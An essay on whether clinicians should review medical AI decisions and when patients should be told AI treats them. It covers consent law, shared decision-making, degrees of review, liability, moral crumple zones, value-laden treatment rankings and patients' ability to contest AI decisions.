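# Clinician oversight of medical AI, and telling patients before AI treats them on its own

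## Consent, shared decisions and the degrees of AI involvement in care

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses a patient's data to do work a clinician would otherwise do, such as reading a scan, making a diagnosis or writing a prescription. Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues point out in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care* that most of these systems only advise a doctor, who looks at the output and decides. A few do more than advise. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which screens diabetic patients for eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image, and Utah has hosted trials of AI prescribing in 2026.

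People disagree about whether a clinician should stay involved in every decision that AI influences, and about whether patients should know, or have the chance to refuse, before AI treats them on its own. Both disputes draw on informed consent and shared decision-making, ideas that predate medical AI.

### Informed consent

Informed consent is a patient's voluntary agreement to care, given after hearing what matters to the decision and with a real option to refuse. It became the dominant doctrine in clinical practice during the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, it replaced an ethos of trusting physicians' decisions, often because people assumed that the doctor knows best. The usual justification is autonomy. Two sensible people with the same illness may disagree about whether a longer life is better than a more comfortable one, and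 medical knowledge does not determine which either of them should prefer.

The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* sets out the seven elements into which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress divided consent. The patient must be competent and must decide voluntarily. The clinician discloses the material information and recommends a plan, and the patient has to understand both. The patient then decides in favour of the plan and authorises it. Information is material if a reasonable patient would consider it important in deciding whether to accept care.

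Courts have disagreed over whether the patient's view should determine what a doctor must disclose. Under the physician-based test, which the Kansas Supreme Court applied in *Natanson v. Kline* in 1960, a doctor must tell the patient what a reasonable doctor would in the same circumstances. Under the patient-based test, the doctor must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., adopted that test in *Canterbury v. Spence* in 1972, in a case where a surgeon had not told a young man that a back operation could paralyse him. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found US jurisdictions roughly evenly divided between the two tests, but added that the distinction can blur in practice.

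If doctors customarily don't tell patients about the AI software they use, the physician-based test makes that custom the legal standard, but under the patient-based test custom is no defence and a court has to ask what patients would care about.

American consent law also has limits. To win damages, a patient must show that the doctor failed to disclose a specific risk, that the risk came about, and that the patient or a prudent person in the same position would have chosen differently had they known. A patient who was told nothing but came to no harm therefore has no such claim. The claim also fails if an exception such as an emergency applies. Some states limit the duty to disclose to surgery and other invasive procedures, so it does not cover an ordinary prescription. Cohen reports that most courts concentrate on the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, the alternatives (including doing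 nothing), and the risks and benefits of each, which does not include how the doctor arrived at the recommendation.

The leading British authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a risk of 9 to 10% that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her. The obstetrician's policy was not to mention this risk because most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was against their interests. The baby was injured during the birth.

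Until then British courts had largely judged a doctor's advice by the professional practice test, or Bolam test, under which a doctor had to act in a way that a responsible body of medical opinion would accept. The court stopped using this test for the disclosure of risks. The judges reasoned that doctors learn from medical training how likely a complication is, but not how much a patient is entitled to know, so differences between doctors on that point reflect their attitudes to patients and not their science. A risk is now material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

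The judges in *Montgomery* said that whether a risk is material cannot be reduced to a percentage. It also depends on the kind of harm, its effect on the patient's life, and the available alternatives. If courts applied that reasoning to AI, a low error rate would not by itself make the software's role immaterial, and a patient who had told her doctor that she distrusts computers would have a stronger claim to know about it than one who had not. This is an extrapolation, because *Montgomery* concerned the risks of a treatment, not how a doctor came to recommend it.

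The duty to inform patients has exceptions. A patient may decline to hear about risks. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, and may withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health, though not merely because the patient might then make a choice the doctor thinks unwise. The professional practice test also still governs which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to need discussing, according to the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy's summary of the UK Supreme Court ruling in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). In that case, a cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a patient because she did not think them appropriate for him.

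*Montgomery* also requires doctors to have a dialogue with the patient. Overwhelming the patient with technical detail or collecting a signature on a form does not fulfil this duty.

### Shared decision-making

Shared decision-making is a more developed form of the dialogue, in which clinician and patient choose together. They combine the clinician's medical knowledge with the patient's values and circumstances, which she knows best.

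Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, divided the conversation into three steps that a busy doctor could remember. In "team talk", the clinician explains that there is a choice, offers support and asks about the patient's goals. In "option talk", the clinician and patient compare the alternatives and the harms and benefits of each. In "decision talk", they choose the option that fits the patient's informed preferences. The conversation can return to earlier steps and may take more than one visit. The model came out of a wide consultation, but mostly with professionals. Of the 153 people who completed its main survey, 7 described themselves as patients. As'ad, Faran and Joharji (2025), in *AI-Supported Shared Decision-Making (AI-SDM)*, end their version with implementation, when the patient follows the plan and the clinician follows up.

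AI can enter at each of these steps, and before the first. An imaging system that flags or misses a tumour determines what the conversation will be about. During team talk, or in the days before it, a digital tool can ask the patient which outcomes matter most to her and suggest questions to bring.

AI has the most potential uses in option talk. A large language model, a system that generates text from patterns in a vast body of writing, can put a dense leaflet into plain language. A separate prediction model can estimate the patient's chance of a complication. In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) insist on keeping these two tasks separate, because a language model can produce a plausible percentage that has no basis. Even rewriting carries some danger. In a Korean study they review, edited consent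 forms for liver surgery had shorter sentences and scored better on two readability measures, but reviewers rated their descriptions of risk lower.

By the decision talk stage, the software may be shaping the choice itself. Koliou and colleagues illustrate this gradual shift with an imaginary tool for bowel surgery patients. It starts as an approved leaflet. Its makers add a chatbot that answers questions from the leaflet, then an individual risk estimate, then a ranking of the treatments. To rank them, the tool has to weigh survival against outcomes such as living with a stoma (an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body), using weights that someone other than the patient has chosen. The reviewers propose grading AI by how far it influences treatment, and letting a tool's most influential function determine the safeguards for the whole tool. Nobody has yet tested this grading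 in practice.

Implementation gets less attention than the steps before it, but it involves many small decisions. Doctors adjust doses and renew prescriptions, and each renewal amounts to a judgement that the original choice is still right.

### One prescription at five levels of AI involvement

Suppose a 61-year-old man has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for three years and asks for another ninety days' supply. The answer is usually yes, but suppose a blood test last month showed that his kidneys were working less well. A careful doctor would want to speak to him before renewing the prescription, but the AI system misses the result.

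**Assistive AI** summarizes the record for his doctor and suggests a renewal. She decides whether to write the prescription, so she can stop the mistake by checking the laboratory results herself.

Under **prior review**, often called "human in the loop", the system decides to renew the prescription and prepares it, and the doctor must approve it before it goes to the pharmacy. She can still prevent the error, as she could with assistive AI, but she starts from a finished decision. With forty more approvals waiting, she might not open the laboratory results.

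Under **after-the-fact review**, one form of "human on the loop", the system decides on a prescription and sends it to the pharmacy. A doctor reads it later, perhaps that evening or a few days afterward. She can cancel the rest of the supply but cannot undo the doses the patient has already taken. How much protection this gives depends on the drug and the delay. A check the next morning protects the patient almost as well as one beforehand if the harm would build up over weeks, but it comes too late for an injection that acts within a minute.

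Under a **sample audit**, clinicians read only a fraction of the renewals after they have taken effect. If they read one in twenty, picked at random, the chance that anyone reads this man's renewal is 5%, and most probably no clinician ever learns of the mistake. The audit is much more likely to catch an error that repeats. If the system makes the same error for *n* patients, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 64% for 20 patients and over 99% for 100. Treating this as the chance of catching the error assumes that the reviewer recognises it on seeing it, which is a large assumption. A sample audit mainly checks whether the system is sound, so it protects later patients far more than this one.

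With **no routine review**, the system makes the decision and a clinician checks it only when prompted, for example by a pharmacist's query, a complaint or a hospital admission.

Care is fully autonomous when an AI system makes and carries out a clinical decision without a clinician approving it before it takes effect. Care still counts as fully autonomous if clinicians review the decisions afterward, audit a sample of them, or do no routine review. A company can truthfully advertise "clinician oversight" whether clinicians approve decisions beforehand or only review them afterward.

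The word "autonomous" is no more reliable. The American Medical Association (AMA), which publishes the codes US doctors use to report their services, defined three levels of autonomous AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*. In the wording before a 2026 revision, a Level I system offers options and a clinician must act to implement them. A Level II system initiates the diagnosis or management, with an alert or a chance to override. A Level III system initiates management, and a clinician who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it. The revision kept the core structure, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The AMA's "autonomous" therefore includes systems that can do nothing until a clinician acts, which would count here as assistive AI or prior review. The levels also depend on what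 a clinician must do to intervene, not on how many decisions anyone checks, so a sample audit and no review at all could both fall under Level III.

The patient can also stop the renewal at every level of AI involvement, by not taking the tablets and ringing the surgery about his blood test. He has much less reason to do so if he believes his doctor has already looked.

### What "consent for AI" can mean

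The phrase "consent for AI" covers three questions that Koliou and colleagues separate: whether the patient agrees to the treatment, whether he should know about AI's part in the decision, and whether anyone may lawfully use his data for the purpose. An answer to one does not settle the others. The man with the blood-pressure tablet agreed to the drug three years ago, after a proper conversation, and is content to keep taking it. He may also have signed a form that lets the clinic send his record to a software company. He may still not know that no doctor considered this renewal.

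Cohen gives an example from the assistive end of the scale. A doctor recommends removing a patient's prostate and carefully explains the operation, its benefits and the risk of impotence and incontinence. This covers the usual list of disclosures, but she does not tell the patient that an AI system picked surgery over monitoring the cancer.

Separate rules govern permission to use patient data. Shaw and colleagues, writing mainly about Swiss law, argue that a hospital processing records on its own systems needs no extra permission just because the software involves AI, while one that sends records to an outside company may have to inform patients and let them opt out. That duty would apply to any outside processing, with or without AI. The discussion below addresses the more contested question of whether to tell patients about AI's part in the decision.

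People often confuse two forms of disclosure. Notification means telling patients that AI is or will be involved in their care, while consent means asking their permission. "An AI system will process your renewal" is a notification. "An AI system can renew this today, or a clinician can look at it by Thursday. Which would you like?" is a request for consent, provided that the clinician really is available and the patient knows enough to choose. A message that lets patients object by a certain date gives them a chance to refuse, but their silence counts as agreement even if they never read it.

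Asking a patient for permission does not guarantee consent. Shaw and colleagues imagine a doctor who says that she is using AI and asks whether that is all right. The patient may well say yes, but his choice is not informed unless she has explained what the system does. And if his only alternative is to go without his tablets, his agreement is hardly voluntary, however well she explains the system.

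## The case for a clinician making the final decision

Most professional medical organizations hold that AI may advise but a clinician should make the final decision. Their recent policies allow AI a larger role than that position suggests.

### What the professional bodies ask for

The American Medical Association (AMA) uses the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that the software should add to a doctor's judgement. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, argued that patients deserve a physician who understands their individual needs, and that any use of AI in care must come with accountability and physician oversight. The American College of Physicians took the same position two years earlier, according to Medical Xpress' *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician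 decision-making, not replace it* (2024).

At the same meeting, though, AMA delegates set conditions for AI that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, including in prescribing. As Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (2026), such a tool must work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction. Auditable data must show that it is safe and effective, and rules on liability and documentation must apply to it. The AMA's non-binding October 2026 framework for AI that performs clinical functions is more flexible. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the framework's central principle is that AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through performance, so that oversight can change as the evidence does. In November the AMA announced a policy against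 licensing AI as a physician, in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. Read together, these texts would let doctors delegate more to AI as evidence accumulates, but would not let AI practise independently of them.

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, has a stricter rule. Its statement adopted in October 2025 defines "physician-in-the-loop" to mean that a licensed physician must review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they shape clinical care (WMA, 2025). Yet the preamble accepts that AI may perform some specific, well-defined tasks independently, under human accountability. The two passages are hard to reconcile, because a system whose every output a physician must review first is not performing any clinical task independently.

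The WMA used broader wording when it addressed the World Health Organization (WHO) on behalf of doctors, dentists, nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists. WHPA's *EB158 Individual Statement* (2025) asks regulators to ensure that "licensed health professionals" keep final clinical authority, which would allow a pharmacist or nurse to make the final decision.

The first principle of the WHO's 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, is that humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. This does not settle whether a clinician must approve each decision, since a hospital that audits a system and can switch it off also has some control over it. Montanari Vergallo, Campanozzi and colleagues (2025) review the guidance in *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* and share its caution about error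 and bias. But they accept that AI may make precise, well-defined decisions where strong clinical evidence shows that it outperforms people, because some patients would otherwise suffer or die avoidably.

### The argument from knowledge

A doctor can examine a patient, ask follow-up questions and notice things that nobody thought to record. One argument for giving her the final decision runs as follows:

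1. The right decision often depends on facts about the patient that the AI never received.
2. A clinician can discover those facts and judge what they mean.
3. Therefore a clinician should make the final decision.

*Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging* (Rahmim, Bayasi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of prostate cancer treatment, during which changes in a patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, affect what his doctors should do next. A tool that reads only his scans cannot take these changes into account. Doctors also have thousands of hours of experience with rare and atypical cases, which current models do not replicate.

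Developers can supply some of this missing information. An AI system can read haemoglobin results if someone connects it to the patient's record, and Rahmim and colleagues themselves want AI that looks for missing context. The argument is stronger where the missing fact is not in any record. The man who wants more blood-pressure tablets may sway as he gets up from his chair, which suggests his dose is too high. He may admit, if someone asks in the right way, that he stopped taking the tablets in March, or he may have changed his mind about what he wants from treatment.

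People disagree about whether only a clinician can draw out such facts. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes an article claiming that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called an art. He may be right, but his reply gives no example of something the AI would fail to learn. The findings of a physical examination are one example, because a chatbot cannot press on a patient's abdomen.

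The argument also depends on the clinician having met the patient. A doctor who approves renewals from a queue reads the same record as the AI and knows nothing more unless she remembers the patient or calls him. The argument therefore supports examining and talking to patients, but it supports prior review only when the reviewer has done this or can arrange to.

The missing facts also matter more for some tasks than for others. Rahmim and colleagues accept that image-only systems have proved useful in breast cancer screening and in spotting blocked arteries in the brain, and that radiologists often read scans well with little knowledge of the patient's history.

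### The argument from safety

A second judge may be valuable even if she knows no more than the first:

1. AI systems make mistakes, and some of these would harm patients.
2. A clinician who considers the same case will recognise some of the mistakes and stop them.
3. She will not do as much harm by overruling decisions that were correct.
4. Therefore patients are safer if a clinician reviews each decision before it takes effect.

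The third premise is easy to overlook, and it becomes more important as AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of the errors and wrongly overturns a fraction *f* of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors and overturns 1% of its correct decisions. She would reduce a 10% error rate to 5.9%, but a 2% error rate only to 1.98%. The second improvement would hardly justify her salary. However, this calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Wrongly refusing a prescription renewal may mean the patient has to make a phone call, while wrongly approving one may damage his kidneys, so an overcautious reviewer can still do more good than harm.

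The second premise depends on the clinician making different mistakes from the AI. If the AI misses one dangerous drug interaction in fifty, a doctor misses one in ten, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in five hundred. But the doctor usually sees the AI's conclusion before forming her own, and often works from the same incomplete record, so she will tend to miss the same interactions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, increases this overlap.

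The safety argument needs evidence that reviewers catch errors in practice, and some of the evidence is discouraging. Rahmim and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They think a doctor and an AI do better together when the doctor has something to actively question, rather than just a finished answer to accept or reject.

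Reviewers can also lose the skills they need to disagree with the AI. The WMA therefore wants health-care organisations to give doctors refresher training with simulated cases, and to document how care would continue if the AI failed.

The second judge doesn't have to be a doctor for the safety argument to hold. A pharmacist who checks each prescription for drug interactions might catch more of them than a physician with a long queue. Separate software might too, if it made different mistakes from the AI it was checking.

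### The argument from responsibility

The professional bodies also care about what happens after a decision goes wrong. Their argument starts from what a patient is owed:

1. Someone must answer to the patient for a clinical decision, by explaining it and by facing the consequences if it was careless.
2. An AI system cannot do this. It has no licence to lose and no money with which to pay damages.
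3. A clinician who makes the final decision can.
4. Therefore a clinician should make the final decision.

The WMA accordingly insists that final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy must always lie with the physician.

A clinician has to understand a decision to explain it. Montanari Vergallo and colleagues argue that a doctor can assess an AI recommendation, and use it as a second opinion, only if she can see the reasons for it. Otherwise she can tell the patient little more than that the software recommended the treatment. This requirement need not be absolute. Doctors justify prescribing some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands by pointing to trials in similar patients, and they could justify relying on an opaque but well-tested AI system in the same way. The WMA allows for this by asking for more explanation as the clinical risk and the system's autonomy increase.

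The larger gap is between the third premise and the conclusion. A hospital or a software company can also be answerable. A law could require the company to explain its system's decisions, carry insurance and compensate the patients it harms. The argument shows that some person or organisation must be answerable for each decision, but defenders of clinician control need a further reason why it should be the clinician.

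One reason for a clinician to make the final decision is that the law has not yet made anyone else responsible for it. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for the problems it causes. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether a company whose AI renews prescriptions would bear the same responsibility. Courts have not decided, mostly because nobody has brought them a case. Until they do, a patient injured by autonomous AI may not know whom to sue, whereas a patient injured by a doctor's decision does. This is a good reason for caution now, but it would no longer apply if a statute settled who is responsible.

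### Liability when a doctor uses AI

Keeping a doctor in charge makes it clear whom to sue, but may be unfair to the doctor. Under US malpractice law, she can face blame for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "double bind".

The AMA has long tried to limit this exposure. In 2023 it committed to seeking limits on physicians' liability for using AI, according to Medical Economics. Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the association, told TechNation that placing all the liability for a faulty algorithm on the end user would be misguided, since the developer, the vendor or the organisation that bought it may be at fault. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA's delegates went further in November 2026. They want laws that protect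 physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, and they want the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient.

Doctors can consistently ask for the final say without accepting all the legal liability, although critics could object that the two should go together. A surgeon, for example, is responsible for choosing the right implant and fitting it properly, while the manufacturer is responsible if the implant breaks because it was badly made. The WMA similarly holds that physicians have final responsibility for care and that developers, physicians and health-care organisations share legal liability according to their roles.

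The AMA's proposals would still solve only part of the double bind. They would protect a doctor who ignores good advice, and one who follows bad advice from a defective product. But an AI system that is right about 98 patients in 100 may not be legally defective merely because it is wrong about the other two. If a doctor follows its advice on one of those two, she is still the obvious person to sue.

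### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a more basic problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator protects an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, though she had little control over it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors more than on how automation had changed their job and left them to take over suddenly in an emergency.

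A doctor who approves AI prescriptions in bulk could be in the same position. If she has no time to open the laboratory results, the patient can blame her for signing, but her signature does not make the prescription any safer. The company can also point out that a physician approved it. This undermines the responsibility argument, because we hold people answerable partly so that they will take care, and that does not work if they could not have prevented the harm.

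Aránguiz Dias and colleagues warn of a related danger, an "accountability vacuum" in which developers describe their systems as mere tools, the organisations deploying them point to the vendors' promises, and clinicians bear the liability whatever they do. The AMA's October framework would assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a reviewer who can only click "approve" would carry little blame, and less than whoever designed her job.

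Defenders of clinician control can reply that Elish's objection applies only to nominal review, and that the remedy is to give the reviewer real authority, enough time and the right information.

A clinician with real authority can change or refuse the AI's decision, and can have the system stopped if it keeps making the same mistake. Her employer must not punish her for using that power. The World Medical Association (WMA) asks for ways to override AI recommendations and for freedom to report incidents. It also opposes using data about clinicians' work to penalise them or set unrealistic quotas. This matters because a manager can discourage clinicians from refusing AI decisions just by counting how often they do it.

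Whether a clinician has enough time to review the AI's decisions depends partly on how many there are. If a proper check takes three minutes, forty prescription renewals take two hours. A clinic that sets aside twenty minutes for them gives the reviewer thirty seconds for each.

To make the final decision, the clinician needs the patient's record, the data the system used, the reasons for its output and some idea of how reliable it is for patients like the one being treated. Rahmim and colleagues report that AI tools rarely show physicians, case by case, how far to trust an output or where their scrutiny would help most. An AMA policy described in The Hearing Review's *AMA Adopts New Policy for Transparency in AI Tools for Medical Care* calls for explanations that physicians can interpret, and for third parties, not developers, to judge whether the tools provide them.

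These conditions answer the crumple-zone objection, but they cost money. If checking a decision properly takes as long as making it, prior review uses up most of the time AI was supposed to save. A clinic then has to pay for real review, accept nominal review, or restrict AI to tasks that are much quicker to check than to do.

### Why developers keep AI under supervision

Health-care AI mostly remained under supervision in late 2025, regardless of how it was marketed. Between August and December 2025, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about "agentic" AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. The interviewees were developers, people who fit AI into clinical work, and clinicians who use it. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and the researchers coded the transcripts for common themes.

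Nearly all of the 20 participants said that current systems need continuing human oversight, particularly for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. The autonomous eye-screening system IDx-DR was already on the market, so the researchers go too far in concluding that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings. Their finding is better evidence of what the participants had encountered.

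Many of the participants' reasons concerned reliability. Language models invent some facts and leave out others. One participant pointed out that omitting the milligrams from a drug dose is immediately dangerous. Another described asking a model which clinical trials a patient was eligible for and getting four in one answer and none in the next. Participants could not agree on what to measure before trusting a system to act alone. They also thought the acceptable error rate depends on the setting, because a family doctor can correct a mistake at the next visit and an emergency doctor often cannot.

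Participants also raised liability. One said that surgeons may distrust a tool because they are "on the hook" for the result. Another said that society has no framework for letting something that is sometimes wrong operate in a high-stakes environment.

Participants saw agentic AI succeeding mainly in paperwork, such as clinical notes, billing and requests for insurers' approval. It also helped with some clinical decisions, provided that a clinician approved them. One participant described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, which are implants that send electrical pulses into the brain. It cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes per patient to five, and the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect. If that account is accurate, clinicians can sometimes review an AI's work properly without spending much time on it.

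The sample leaned towards technical people at universities, research institutions and technology companies. It included few frontline clinicians with little experience of AI, and patients and regulators were also underrepresented. The interviews explain why insiders are cautious, but they did not test whether supervision protects patients. Some of the insiders' reasons for caution could also change without any improvement in the technology. If legislators made developers liable for what their systems decide, surgeons would have less to fear from a tool's mistakes, even if the tool still made the same ones, such as leaving out the milligrams.

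## How a clinician's involvement can protect the patient's own choice

An AI system could get every medical fact right and still recommend a treatment the patient does not want. To rank treatments, it needs a goal, such as keeping the patient alive for as long as possible, and patients do not all share the same goal. So there may be a reason for clinicians to stay involved regardless of how often AI makes mistakes.

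### Ranking treatments by a fixed goal

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, made this argument about Watson for Oncology, which IBM marketed to cancer doctors in the 2010s. Watson took a patient's details from the medical record, and the doctor checked them and added what was missing. Watson then sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended), drawing on published research and training by oncologists at a New York cancer centre. It ranked the treatments by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back.

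McDougall objects that the ranking used the same goal for every patient and that this goal was hard to see. A doctor could easily mistake a green label for the medically correct answer, when it was correct only for a patient who wanted what the software maximised. McDougall fears that medicine, having moved away from "doctor knows best", could end up with "computer knows best".

She describes Watson's goal as maximising lifespan, but disease-free survival isn't quite the same thing, because a drug can delay a cancer's return without making anyone live longer. She is a careful critic and still confused the two, so a busy oncologist probably could as well.

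One reply is that the patient's values can come in after Watson has ranked the options, since Watson also displayed side effects and the doctor could go through the list with her patient. McDougall thinks this is too late, because the patient's values should determine the order of the list, and a patient who only reacts to a finished ranking has a smaller part in the decision. This is plausible, but whether a ranking leads patients away from what they want is an empirical question.

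Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose a way to measure how ranking treatments affects patients' choices. They borrow value-congruence from research on patient decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help people compare treatments. A choice is value-congruent if it matches what the patient says matters to her. Researchers could show some patients a ranked list and others the same treatments in no particular order, then compare how often each group's choices fit their stated values. Debrabander and Mertes collected no data, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

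### Two treatments and two rankings

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer can have treatment A, which gives 24 months of life on average, or treatment B, which gives 18. Treatment A has harsher side effects. Health economists often score quality of life on a scale where 1 means full health and 0 means a state no better than death. Say that the average patient scores life on A at 0.6 and life on B at 0.9. Multiplying time by quality gives quality-adjusted life:

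- Treatment A: 24 × 0.6 = 14.4 months
- Treatment B: 18 × 0.9 = 16.2 months

A system that ranks by length of life will recommend A, and one that ranks by quality-adjusted life will recommend B. Neither has made a mistake. More medical data might make the estimates more accurate, but would not determine which goal to use.

Switching every system to quality-adjusted life would not solve the problem, because the score of 0.6 reflects other people's opinions. This woman may mind the side effects less than they do. If she scores life on A above 0.675, A also comes out ahead on quality-adjusted life (at 0.7 it gives 16.8 months). The multiplication also assumes that she would trade time for quality at a constant rate. If her daughter is getting married in 20 months, she may care mainly about her chance of being alive for the wedding, however ill she feels, and neither total measures that chance.

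A doctor can tell a patient that the better treatment depends on what the patient wants, and ask what they hope to do with the time ahead. The doctor can also ask how side effects would affect that patient's life. Numb fingers might be a nuisance to one person but end a violinist's career. The doctor might suggest an option that isn't on the list, such as starting with one treatment and switching to the other if the side effects become too much. The doctor can also raise the question again in two months, when the patient may feel differently.

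This depends on the doctor realising that the ranking has a goal, which may not be one that any patient would choose. Montanari Vergallo and colleagues discuss a system that predicts how long seriously ill patients will live and identifies those who should stay at home because hospital would not help them. If its designers had configured it around hospital costs and a doctor accepted its output uncritically, her patients would receive a financial judgement as medical advice. Her involvement would then make things worse, because patients have more reason to trust the advice when it comes from her.

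### When nobody can give the reasons

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch (2021) worry more about "black-box" systems, whose output not even the engineers who built them can explain, than about conflicts over values, which they think are easier to resolve. If a system recommends a treatment that clashes with what the patient cares about, she and her doctor can look for another one.

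Bjerring and Busch imagine a system that outperforms every human expert, so that a doctor should normally follow it, as a family doctor follows a specialist. Their patient, Mary, learns that she has a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. When she asks why her risk is so high, her doctor cannot tell her. In a second version, the system predicts that removing both breasts has the best odds of success and that hormone treatment, which Mary would much prefer, has low odds. The doctor can describe the side effects of each, but cannot explain why hormone treatment would probably fail. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary cannot make an informed decision.

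That seems too strong. If the odds are reliable, Mary can weigh them against what the operation would do to her life, and many patients make hard decisions with no better information. But if she doesn't know which entries in her record the prediction relied on, she loses the chance to point out that one of them is wrong.

Bjerring and Busch consider the philosopher Alex John London's objection that ordinary medicine is often opaque too. They answer that a doctor can at least describe the trial of an unexplained drug, including who took part and how they fared, whereas a black-box system may rely on some unintelligible mixture of education, coffee consumption and holidays in Italy. This answer is only partly convincing, because a doctor could describe the tests of a black-box system to Mary in the same way.

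Keeping a doctor involved does not give Mary reasons for the recommendation, because the doctor has none to give. Bjerring and Busch's argument is better suited to deciding which systems a hospital should buy and what it should demand from developers than to deciding who should approve each recommendation.

### Contesting a decision

Patients might need less than a full explanation. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that a patient should be able to contest an AI diagnosis, which means questioning it, getting reasons for it and having it reconsidered. Holm (2024) lists contestability separately from a right to refuse AI care altogether.

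Ploug and Holm call the bare right to contest "empty", because saying "I disagree" achieves little if the patient has no information to support the objection. They identify four things a patient may want to challenge and thirteen pieces of information that would let the patient do so. The table below groups the thirteen and applies them to the man from the earlier example, whose blood-pressure tablets an AI system renewed after missing a worrying kidney test.

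| What he can contest | What he must be able to find out | A question he might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The use of his data | The types of data the system used, and their sources | Did it read last month's kidney test? |
| Bias | The data developers trained it on, who labelled that data, and how they tested for bias | Did they test it on people my age? |
| Performance | How accurate it is and how anyone measured this; the main facts behind the decision, the alternatives, and what would prompt a new decision | Would weaker kidneys have changed the answer? |
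| The division of labour | What the AI did, what health professionals did, and who is responsible | Did my doctor look at this? |

His first question would have exposed the mistake, but only if he had thought to ask it. Being able to contest a decision can therefore make care safer as well as protect the patient's choice.

Ploug and Holm do not want to hand all thirteen items to every patient. They expect that most people will never contest anything, but developers and hospitals must have the answers ready and staff must be able to explain them, which costs money. Hospitals would not have to use simpler, less accurate systems, because a patient can have all of this information without anyone being able to retrace the software's calculations.

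Ploug and Holm also think patients should be able to contest human diagnoses, because clinicians can be biased too and nobody can fully reconstruct their reasoning. Some of the women in *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* similarly thought any screening service should provide contestability, with or without AI, so they didn't vote for it as one of the values that mattered most.

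Ploug and Holm wrote their list of thirteen items for diagnosis, and it is incomplete for treatment because it omits the system's goal. The woman choosing between A and B could receive every item and still not learn that the software ranks options by length of life. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* fills this gap. It includes questioning the goal as well as the result in contestability, because a system prompted from an insurer's perspective may favour different outcomes from one prompted from a patient's, even when the clinical facts are the same.

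Patients who question a decision also need someone to work out what is bothering them. Software can show which features of a scan or record matter most to an AI system, but Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that this often isn't what the patient wants to know. She may want to know how certain the diagnosis is. If she is surprised because her neighbour had the same symptoms but a different diagnosis, she needs to know why the doctor ruled that diagnosis out, and many systems don't produce such a comparison. If she suspects that something is wrong, the answer she needs depends on the reason, such as distrust of the manufacturer or a belief that the staff have had too little training. Ploug and Holm make the clinician responsible for identifying the patient's concern. Sometimes no explanation will satisfy her because she thinks the decision is wrong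 and wants someone to review it, perhaps as a second opinion.

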